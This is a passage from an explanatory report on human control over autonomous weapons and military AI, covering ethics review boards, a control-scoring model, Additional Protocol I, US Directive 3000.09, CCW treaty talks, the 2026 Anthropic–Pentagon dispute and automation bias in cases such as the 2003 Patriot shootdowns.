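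Principles can conflict, for example when the more robust of two systems is also the less transparent. The board balances them by deciding which principle comes first under which conditions, and how strictly a project must meet each requirement. If a supplier will not explain how it built a system, the gap in responsibility is the same whether the system orders boots or selects targets. But the consequences are far worse when it selects targets, so the board would tolerate much less secrecy there.

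The board could set default requirements for newly purchased systems below a certain level of risk and individually examine only those above it. At the air base, the project team would have to meet the third requirement by describing an override before anyone designed the classifier, when adding one would cost least.

The authors wrote the paper's requirements themselves, as illustrations, without such a board. The rule that everyone affected should find the outcome fair is also hard to meet in war. Civilians in the enemy's country bear some of the greatest risks and are the most likely to be hit by mistake, but they would have no seat of their own on the board. The paper relies on civil society groups and humanitarian organisations to speak for them.

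Blanchard and colleagues discuss a different set of trade-offs, which arise when an institution writes its guidance. They identify five.

- **Stages.** Dividing a system's life into too few stages leaves blind spots, and dividing it into too many makes the guidance unwieldy.
- **Participants.** A wider group gives the guidance more legitimacy, but a large group is hard to involve in a meaningful way, and secrecy may deny its members the facts they need.
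- **Accountability.** Checks before deployment are good at making people comply with the principles. Reports afterwards are better at explaining to others what happened.
- **Audits.** Internal auditors see more, and external auditors are more impartial. Numerical measures help to predict how a system will behave, but they can hide conflicts between principles and draw attention to the measure itself.
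- **Transparency.** Some information has to stay secret. An institution can still publish the criteria by which it decides what to withhold.

A numerical audit can miss whether officers or software decide to fire. For example, an auditor who checked only the 97.9% accuracy figure would see no difference between a base where officers decide and one where software fires by itself.

Blanchard and colleagues also reviewed existing guidance from two US defence bodies and Australia's defence research organisation. They found that the American guidance left difficult ethical judgements to practitioners. For example, one US checklist includes a question about whether the team has clearly defined its tasks, but no criteria for a good answer.

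### Scoring control over cyber weapons

In October 2026, Nayak and colleagues tried to quantify part of this judgement. They score a state's control over an autonomous cyber weapon from 0 to 1 on each of five dimensions. These are how well the state understands the weapon, how well it can predict the targets, whether someone can abort an action, how long there is to undo an action after it is noticed, and whether outsiders can review the records afterwards. The total is a weighted average in which the ability to abort counts most.

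| Dimension | Weight | NotPetya | Volt Typhoon | Hypothetical defensive system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Predict | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Override | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Time | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Audit | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese operation that kept access to parts of US critical infrastructure for at least five years. It scored highest of the eleven real operations in the study. The hypothetical system defends a state's own networks, has a kill switch, and submits its logs to legislators every 30 days.

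The pass mark depends on the target:

pass mark = 0.7 × *π* + 0.3 × (1 − 1/*R*)

Here *π* is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, and *R* is the smallest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. Nayak and colleagues set *R* at 15. If *π* is 0.85, the pass mark is 0.875, and the hypothetical system passes. If the target is certainly civilian, the pass mark rises to 0.98, and the system fails. All of the real operations fall far below both pass marks. The weights and the value of *R* are illustrative, and no court has adopted them.

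Nayak and colleagues tested whether other people would give the same scores by using three instances of a large language model, rather than human experts, to score the eleven operations and the hypothetical system from the scoring rules and one-line summaries. The three sets of scores agreed closely with one another, with a coefficient of 0.97 where 1 is perfect agreement, but differed from the researchers' scores. The hypothetical system received between 0.80 and 0.82, so it failed the test it had passed on the researchers' scores. Every real operation also received a lower score than the researchers had given it, and none scored above 0.37.

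Nayak and colleagues accept that their one example of a compliant system did not hold up, and that it is still unknown whether any usable system could pass. The raters were copies of one model and are likely to judge in similar ways, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers have designed, but not carried out, a study in which a panel of 8 to 15 human experts would set the weights and a separate panel would test the scoring.

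More seriously, the formula could approve an illegal attack. The law forbids attacking a hospital that is serving only as a hospital, however well the attacker controls the weapon. Under the formula, a certainly civilian target only raises the pass mark to 0.98, so a perfectly controlled weapon would pass with a score of 1. An average can also hide a missing safeguard. Nayak and colleagues show that a weapon with perfect marks elsewhere and only 0.60 for override would score 0.88, above the pass mark of 0.875, so they require a separate check of each dimension.

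The scores do not always follow the scoring rules either. A weapon with no way to abort should get 0 for override, but the paper gives NotPetya 0.29 despite describing it as having no built-in abort. Correcting this would lower NotPetya's total to 0.14 and change no verdict, but the discrepancy shows how much discretion the scorer has, even with written rules.

### The worry that any use would pass

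A critic could object that an assessment that leaves the scorer so much discretion can justify anything. At the air base, an officer who wants the software to fire by itself only has to rate a wrong shot as half as bad as a drone getting through. A colleague who opposes the idea can reach the opposite conclusion, also with correct arithmetic, by rating the two as equally bad.

Blanchard and colleagues share some of this worry and warn that the process can become "a tick-box exercise to justify the existing decisions" in an institution that does not take ethics seriously. There is also evidence that written principles alone change little. Both 2024 papers cite a 2018 study in which McNamara and colleagues gave ethical dilemmas to software engineering students and professional developers. Those who had seen a code of ethics answered no differently from those who had not.

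Taddeo and colleagues reply that the protection comes from the procedure around the principles. An independent board sets the requirements, a project cannot move to the next stage until it meets them, and the institution enforces them. Some limits also hold regardless of the benefit, such as the ban on targeting civilians. The framework does exclude some uses, and Taddeo concludes that lethal autonomous weapons are impermissible.

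The reply works well against plainly unlawful uses but is less convincing for uses that the law may leave open, such as the one at the air base. Deverell praises Taddeo's book and her way of sorting military uses by risk, yet he sees no reason to reject autonomous weapons that reach high enough confidence. People can therefore share the framework and still disagree about its most important case. A board would help most by setting the values of *d* and *w*, and publishing them where secrecy allows, before anyone sees the test results.

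Independence is also hard to find. Dstl, the UK Ministry of Defence's laboratory, funded the work on the method, and Taddeo declares in the paper that she sits on the ministry's Ethics Advisory Board. The paper leaves the details of enforcement to later research. Blanchard and colleagues note that it is also unsettled how far people who help write the guidance should answer for mistakes that occur under it.

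### Who sets the permitted uses

In the 2024 method, the board recommends and the institution decides, though the institution may also ask the board to rule on whether a project has met the requirements. Nayak and colleagues would require legislative approval for autonomous cyber weapons that might be used against civilian types of target. Taddeo argued on the podcast that a ministry's policy lacks the legitimacy of a law. Deverell answered that the UK government already considers itself bound by international humanitarian law, and that a debate lasting decades would leave the country vulnerable.

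A 2026 dispute in the United States raised the question of whether a supplier may also limit how the military uses its AI. The AI company Anthropic had an agreement worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the history from a later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On 3 March he formally declared the use of Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days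 later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the department had relied on two different legal rules. In August, a federal judge in California found that one designation was unlawful retaliation and that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

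The department argues that it needs the models for every lawful purpose and cannot depend on a company that might interfere. The appeals court accepted that the department had reason to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions". *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* argues more generally that a supplier can influence military decisions through its terms of use, updates that change what a model will do, and the threat of withdrawing its service, while the state remains legally accountable for the result. The paper proposes that the state should own the software that sets the limits and treat the models as replaceable parts. It also promotes its authors' own design for such a system, which offers little protection if the state itself permits too much.

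Anthropic's case is partly about how its products are used and partly about the government's power. The company did not want them used for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that the department denied it the legally required notice and chance to respond. The request was still pending on 21 October, when Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* that 17 former officials from both parties supported it and warned of a threat to all defence contractors.

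The episode also shows how long withdrawal can take. The 180 days ended on 2 September, but Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* on 11 September that the department was still moving its classified work to other models, about six months after the order.

The two rulings concern the legality of the designations and don't settle whether putting Claude in an autonomous weapon would be justified. The 2024 method gives each side part of what it wants. It makes the defence institution accountable for how it uses a system, which favours the department, and it gives suppliers a seat on the board but no veto. It also requires the institution to specify a use and assess its risks during procurement. A contract for "any lawful use" doesn't specify one, so the department would still have to justify each use later, or the law would be the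 only limit left.

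## What do law and military policy require?

The law already includes a duty to stop an attack in some circumstances. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains most of the modern rules on attacks, provides that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The rule applies to every attack, whether a person or software chose the target.

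The United States and Türkiye have not joined the Protocol. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, also lists the duty as customary law, which binds states outside the treaty. The customary duty is slightly less strict because it requires each side to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones.

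### Who has to stop an attack, and when

The Protocol assigns several other precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but its sentence on cancelling does not specify who must act. The duty to cancel can therefore apply to a pilot who sees a school where the map showed a barracks, as well as to the commander who ordered the strike. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that it understood the duty to apply only to people with the "authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. That limit is sensible for a gunner who has already fired a shell. But on the British reading, if nobody can stop an autonomous weapon after launch, nobody has a duty to cancel or suspend its attack once it is launched.

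An autonomous weapon cannot bear legal obligations. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) states that human commanders and combatants must fulfil the obligations of international humanitarian law, and that a human always makes the decision to launch, even if people talk about a machine "deciding".

The phrase "becomes apparent" is harder to apply. Suppose an army launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles until its sensors find a target and then dives on it. The drone is meant to spend two hours searching for a type of bus that the enemy has requisitioned to carry troops. After forty minutes, one bus drops off its soldiers and goes back to carrying civilians.

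If the operator sees families boarding the bus on the video and can send an abort command, the operator must send it. If the operator has a working link but is looking at another screen, the families' presence has not become apparent to the operator. It may have become apparent to a scout, but stopping the attack then depends on whether the scout can reach someone who can abort it. If there is no link, nobody can stop the attack, even if they know the families are there.

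On a narrow reading, an army could escape the duty by not looking. In a later version of its legal paper, the ICRC (2026) argues that the rest of Article 57 closes much of this loophole. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, and must gather information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. Instructions issued beforehand are not enough on their own. Whoever activates the weapon must also consider every strike it might make, across the whole area and period of its use, and allow for foreseeable changes.

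The army in the example could have foreseen that a requisitioned bus might return to civilian service, so it probably broke the law when it activated the munition. The missing abort command only removed the last chance to correct the mistake. The ICRC wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, partly because the status of these targets rarely changes while the weapon is in the air.

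### Whether the law requires weapons to be recallable

No general rule requires that humans be able to stop a weapon after firing it, and armies lawfully fire shells that nobody can call back. Whether they may ethically use an autonomous weapon they cannot stop is a separate question. The ICRC nonetheless makes two arguments for something close to a legal requirement.

Attackers must take feasible precautions when choosing weapons and methods of attack, so if they have another weapon that would let someone intervene and spare civilians, they may have to use it. According to the ICRC, an army cannot excuse the lack of a precaution by citing the speed of the autonomous weapon it chose. An army with only one kind of munition has no such alternative, although it may have to call off the attack for other reasons.

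In the ICRC's view, an autonomous weapon needs to be designed so that its user can monitor the situation, intervene and deactivate it in time. A weapon that does not allow this must be able to destroy or neutralise itself, and must have a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose.

Older treaties also rely on an automatic mechanism in place of a human one. A 1907 Hague convention prohibited unanchored contact mines at sea unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some munitions from its ban only if, among other conditions, their submunitions can electronically destroy and deactivate themselves.

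A timer limits how long a weapon stays dangerous but, unlike an abort command, does not let anyone respond to what happens in the meantime. A munition that neutralises itself after two hours would still hit the bus after forty minutes. The ICRC accepts that such a mechanism alone does not satisfy the duty to take precautions, so it also wants limits on the area, duration and number of strikes, and wants autonomous weapons kept away from civilians.

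These demands are close to how armed forces mostly use such weapons now. According to the ICRC, almost all of them operate under the real-time supervision of a human who can intervene. Typical examples are the guns that defend ships against missiles and the systems that protect tanks against incoming projectiles. Mines are the exception, and in the ICRC's view, newer offensive weapons, including loitering munitions and swarms, are weakening the present limits. A legal requirement would therefore change little for a ship's defensive gun but much more for a drone sent beyond radio range.

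### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of the same Protocol applies earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This is the closest the law comes to the 2021 principle's requirement that an institution justify its use of AI, but it is much narrower. A weapon passes if it can be used lawfully, even if it is a poor choice, and a state never has to review a decision to forgo a weapon.

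The reviewer can make a weapon's use conditional on an operator being able to fulfil the duty to stop an attack. Suppose a review finds that a munition can tell tanks from lorries in a desert but confuses them in towns. The state could then allow it in the desert, and elsewhere only with an operator who has live video and an abort command. The ICRC thinks a rigorous review should already produce many of the limits it wants in a treaty. It also says a state must review a weapon again if machine learning changes how the weapon selects or attacks targets.

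It is difficult for outsiders to judge how rigorous the reviews are, because each state reviews its own weapons and the Protocol neither prescribes a method nor requires states to publish the results. Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 36 covers software that only recommends targets, but the duty to cancel an attack applies however the attacker found the target.

### The American directive

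Military policies often address system design more directly than the Protocol does. The best known is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to allow a weapon's commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ..."

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve every shot, though people often cite it as doing one or the other. A 2018 US government paper explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. This judgment covers how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require controlling it by hand. A commander can exercise it before launch and have no further part in the attack.

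The directive is strict about approval. In addition to the ordinary legal review, three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or mines.

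One exemption from the senior review covers weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target objects rather than people and that a supervising operator can override them. The classifier at the air base in the previous section might qualify if an officer could interrupt it while it was firing.

The directive describes such an operator as someone who can intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". That standard concerns total damage, so it does not guarantee that the officer can save any particular aircraft. A classifier that fires within a second could hit a light aircraft before the officer looked at it, and still count as supervised if the officer could then switch it off before it hit more aircraft.

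The directive also allows a weapon to stop its own attack. Tests must show that the weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it cannot, it must either end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. A weapon with no radio link can therefore comply by ending the attack itself. This is a better safeguard than a timer because it can respond to limits other than time. However, it only works for limits that someone has specified and that the weapon can detect. A weapon that mistakes a civilian bus for a troop carrier will not detect that it has crossed a limit.

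The 2023 version was still in force in spring 2026. Congress requires the department to report any change within 30 days, to give notice of waivers, and to report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The definition of an autonomous weapon remains in dispute. While the Pentagon was pushing to put more AI into weapons, Tan (July 2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the department's definitions.

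### "Governable" and its relatives

The 2023 revision also contains a sentence from the department's general AI principles. Under the principle of "governable" AI, adopted in February 2020, the department must design systems with the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The Defense Innovation Board's draft, written a few months earlier, referred to "human or automated" disengagement, but the department dropped those words. The final text therefore doesn't specify who or what must disengage a system, and an automatic cut-out seems to satisfy it as well as a switch operated by a person.

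Taddeo and colleagues criticised the board's draft in 2021 for setting no minimum level of control, and the adopted version is open to the same criticism. For example, one base-defence system might let an officer abort each shot, while another shuts itself down after its tenth mistake. Both can deactivate after unintended behaviour, so both appear to be governable, but people living near the base would probably not consider them equally safe.

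The US government would presumably give the same answer it gave about "appropriate" judgment, that no single level suits every system. This has some merit, because requiring that someone always be able to abort an attack would rule out many ordinary guided missiles. But that doesn't mean there should be no minimum. A rule could require that the person who activates a system understand what it may attack, and that someone be able to deactivate any system that makes repeated attacks. This rule would allow those missiles but exclude the second system above, unless the officer were also given a way to deactivate it.

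NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in its AI strategy of October 2021. Its governability principle adds "appropriate human-machine interaction" to the American wording. It also calls for the ability to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation, when a system behaves in an unintended way. An ally could take some other step, such as restricting the system to a smaller area, and still comply.

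British policy has no principle of this name. *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible*, the June 2022 policy, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, people could supervise the system in real time or control it by setting its operating parameters. The second option resembles the American idea of judgment before launch. The ministry's principle of responsibility also calls for clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life, but it doesn't specifically require an abort command.

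In November 2024 the ministry published JSP 936, a joint service publication on dependable AI. It gives the principles more force inside the ministry because staff must follow its directions on assessing ethical risks and on testing and assuring AI. Each defence organisation must also appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, so a British project team has named people to answer to if it decides that a system needs no abort command.

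The widest of these texts is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but it isn't legally binding. It calls on states to have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences, such as in weapons, and to build in safeguards against failure. Disengaging or deactivating a system is again only an example of how to respond to a failure.

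| Text | Force | Approval beforehand | Supervision during use | Stopping the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding within the department | Senior officials, twice, with exemptions and a waiver | Optional, though it can earn an exemption | The weapon ends the engagement or asks an operator if it cannot keep to its limits |
| US "governable" principle (2020) | Department policy | Not covered | Not covered | Ability to disengage or deactivate, by unspecified means |
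| NATO governability (2021) | Political commitment | Not covered | "Appropriate" interaction | Disengagement or deactivation as examples |
| UK policy (2022) | Ministry policy, with directions in JSP 936 | Assessment of ethical risks under JSP 936 | In real time, or through parameters set beforehand | Defined means of control, with no specific duty to provide an abort |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Non-binding | Senior oversight of the most serious uses | Appropriate care by staff | Disengagement or deactivation as examples |

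The American and NATO principles and the Declaration tie deactivation to unintended behaviour by the machine, whereas Article 57 applies when there is a problem with the attack itself. In the bus example, the munition does what its designers intended, so a designer who followed only the principles and the Declaration might provide no way to stop it. But the law would require anyone who knew about the passengers and could abort the attack to do so. An armed force therefore needs a stop command that also works when the weapon is functioning as intended.

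### What the Red Cross wants from a treaty

Article 57 binds people who are able to stop an attack, but it contains no express duty to build weapons they can stop. A new treaty could add such a duty. In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) says it aims to prohibit the most unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and all autonomous weapons that target people. It doubts that sensors can recognise surrender. A sensor may not distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle from one raising it to shoot, and a combatant can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds. An abort command would help little if the operator had only those seconds to notice the change.

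For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants the limits on targets, time, place and scale already described. It also wants humans to supervise the weapons effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate them. It says existing law imposes strict limits, but states disagree on what they are. A treaty would settle some of the disagreement before the weapons spread.

### The wording in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Since 2017 most of the work has taken place in the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS). In 2023 states asked the group to formulate a set of elements for an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW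 GGE* (2026). This wording let states that want a treaty and states that oppose one work on the same document.

Much of the disagreement was about when humans must exercise control. At one consultation, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon starts. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, records his question. The answer determines whether a treaty would require an abort command or accept a careful decision to launch as sufficient control.

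GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an interim draft, provided for timely deactivation "and/or" mechanisms by which a weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself. Because of the "and/or", a state could meet that wording with only a timer that shuts the weapon down.

The draft report that states took into their final week of talks in September 2026 had a paragraph on human judgement and control. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), its components included:

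- oversight by a responsible chain of command;
- limits on the scale, targets, time, area and number of engagements;
- a guarantee that only a human can change the target and mission parameters;
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

Human Rights Watch and the ICRC urged states to keep this detail. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC also objected that the draft did not ban weapons that target people and no longer restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature.

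The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, after changes in the last days. At a preparatory meeting soon afterwards, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). In den Bosch told the same meeting that the report still requires control and human judgement and specifies how people exercise them. In October the South Korean magazine 한겨레21 reported that wording on human control and protection had been dropped (*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나*, 2026). Given these changes, the draft's deactivation clause can't be assumed to be something states agreed to without checking the adopted report.

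The definition in the report also matters for overrides. Shortly before the group adopted it, in den Bosch explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had rejected proposals to consider its purpose or primary function (United Nations transcript). Under that approach, a weapon that can attack on its own would seem to count as autonomous even if its operator normally approves each shot. An abort button would not take it outside the rules, although it would under the Chinese definition of 2018. The title of *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, poses the question "Consensus Without Agreement?" about the definition.

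Türkiye gave some grounds for that suspicion on the same evening. It stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It accepted the text as a technical reference but opposed using it as the basis for a treaty.

### Where the states stand

Many states support a treaty. In September 2025, 42 states declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70. The 42 included France and Germany but not the United Kingdom, according to *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the British campaign group Article 36. At the Review Conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. JURIST reported that the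 campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

They mainly argue that states wrote the existing rules for human decisions about targets, and that each government will otherwise interpret those rules in its own way. Austria also argued that another round of discussion without a clear goal would not settle the issues left open after three years of drafting.

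The United States prefers voluntary norms to new prohibitions. It has also objected to the term "human control", and in March 2026 its delegation reportedly proposed "good faith human judgment and care" instead. This fits Directive 3000.09, which allows a commander to exercise judgment without being able to control the weapon after launch. Other delegations thought the phrase too weak. It would certainly be harder to breach than a requirement for human control, since a commander could act in good faith and with care but still have no way to stop the attack.

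Russia holds that existing humanitarian law fully covers autonomous weapons and sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It regards human control as important for complying with the law, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. It also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. China welcomed the September report and supports developing rules within the Convention, through a mandate that everyone can accept. The United Kingdom called the report a milestone and asked for a next step that could win broad support.

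The case for relying on existing law is stronger for limits on attacks than for human control. The bans on attacking civilians and on disproportionate attacks apply to any weapon, so a treaty that merely repeated them would add little. Existing law is much less specific about whether states must design weapons so that humans can stop them, and it would remain so if each state chose its own form of control.

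### The November decision

The Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. States instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group is to recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and states will decide between them after the drafting is finished. JURIST reported that opposition from the United States and Russia was enough to block a firmer outcome under the consensus rule.

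Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, acknowledged that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

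The mandate is slightly stronger than the previous one because the group now has to produce an instrument, not just elements of one. The group can return to the wording on deactivation, but any state can still block the result. Even a binding protocol would apply only to states that join it.

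## Can a person notice a mistake and decide in time?

A treaty or directive can require an abort command, but a person still has to use it. That person has to notice that something is wrong, judge whether the problem is serious enough to abort, and be willing to override the machine before being certain.

Supervising a reliable machine makes mistakes harder to notice. Attention drifts when nothing needs a person's intervention for hours or weeks, which psychologists call a loss of vigilance. Automation bias, the uncritical acceptance that worried Sharkey, leads to errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Skill also fades, though more slowly. An officer who has let software sort aircraft for years may no longer be able to sort them unaided, and would then have nothing to compare the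 software's answer with.

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting advice that is more reliable than their own judgement, which is known as algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with their own wrong one.

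### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise every shot, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. In principle, the crews who took Patriot to Iraq in 2003 could therefore stop a shot before or after launch.

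Patriot's automatic mode was badly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army's research laboratory who had worked with air-defence systems for more than 35 years, recalls in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear warheads at the edge of space. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but they used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 because people could not engage ballistic missiles manually in the time available. It seemed to work, and the Army came to rely on it. Hawley described the dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992, but it had little effect.

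During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence.

After that, commanders wanted to check again before any shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. While searching for the false missile, the interceptor's seeker found the F-18.

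The crews had very little time. Slides from a course on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) put the flight time of one Iraqi missile at three to four minutes and of another at six to seven, and a crew could use only part of that. According to the slides, failing to fire at a real missile could kill thousands of people, while firing at a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. A crew that was unsure therefore had good reason to let the system shoot.

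The crews also had poor information. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that the system that identifies friendly aircraft by their replies to a coded radio signal had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Links to other radars were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". In 30 days, crews engaged nine enemy missiles amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

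The Army had also trained the operators to trust the software. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". Hawley adds that after 1991 the Army used less experienced crews and gave them less training. He concludes that an automated system with an undertrained crew is in effect fully automated, regardless of what is written in its manual. A general at the Army's air-defence school asked him how anyone could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

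An Army board later concluded that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight, and he doubts that the crew even knew they had fired at an aircraft.

Patriot crews also engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles caused any damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board judged this a substantial success, but the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called the friendly-fire rate, 18% of engagements, unacceptable. Automation was probably necessary against the missiles, and the mistake was to leave the same mode running when almost everything in the sky was friendly.

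Patriot's software in 2003 was simpler than today's AI, but the same problem can arise when people know about a mistake and do not act. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet after identifying it as an anti-ship missile. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio. According to the investigation quoted in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

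### How readily people give way to a machine

Experiments can test how people respond when a machine contradicts them. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) told volunteers that they were directing an armed drone and that a mistake could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, volunteers saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with either an enemy or a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The volunteer then answered again and decided whether to fire.

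| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about killing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference, since people still reversed 65.1% of their identifications when a plain machine gave its answer in a text box. They were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", so they were still somewhat reluctant to kill.

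These figures are less damning than they look, because the volunteers were on average only about 55% confident in their first answers. Those who changed their answers had been less confident than those who kept them. Someone who is half guessing has reason to listen to an adviser that seems competent, and nobody told the volunteers whether they or the robot had been right. Holbrook and colleagues reply that people should be suspicious of an adviser that admits it is fallible and then disagrees with them half the time. The main lesson is probably that people with no independent way to check a machine will often follow it. The Patriot crews were in that position once the aircraft identification system had failed.

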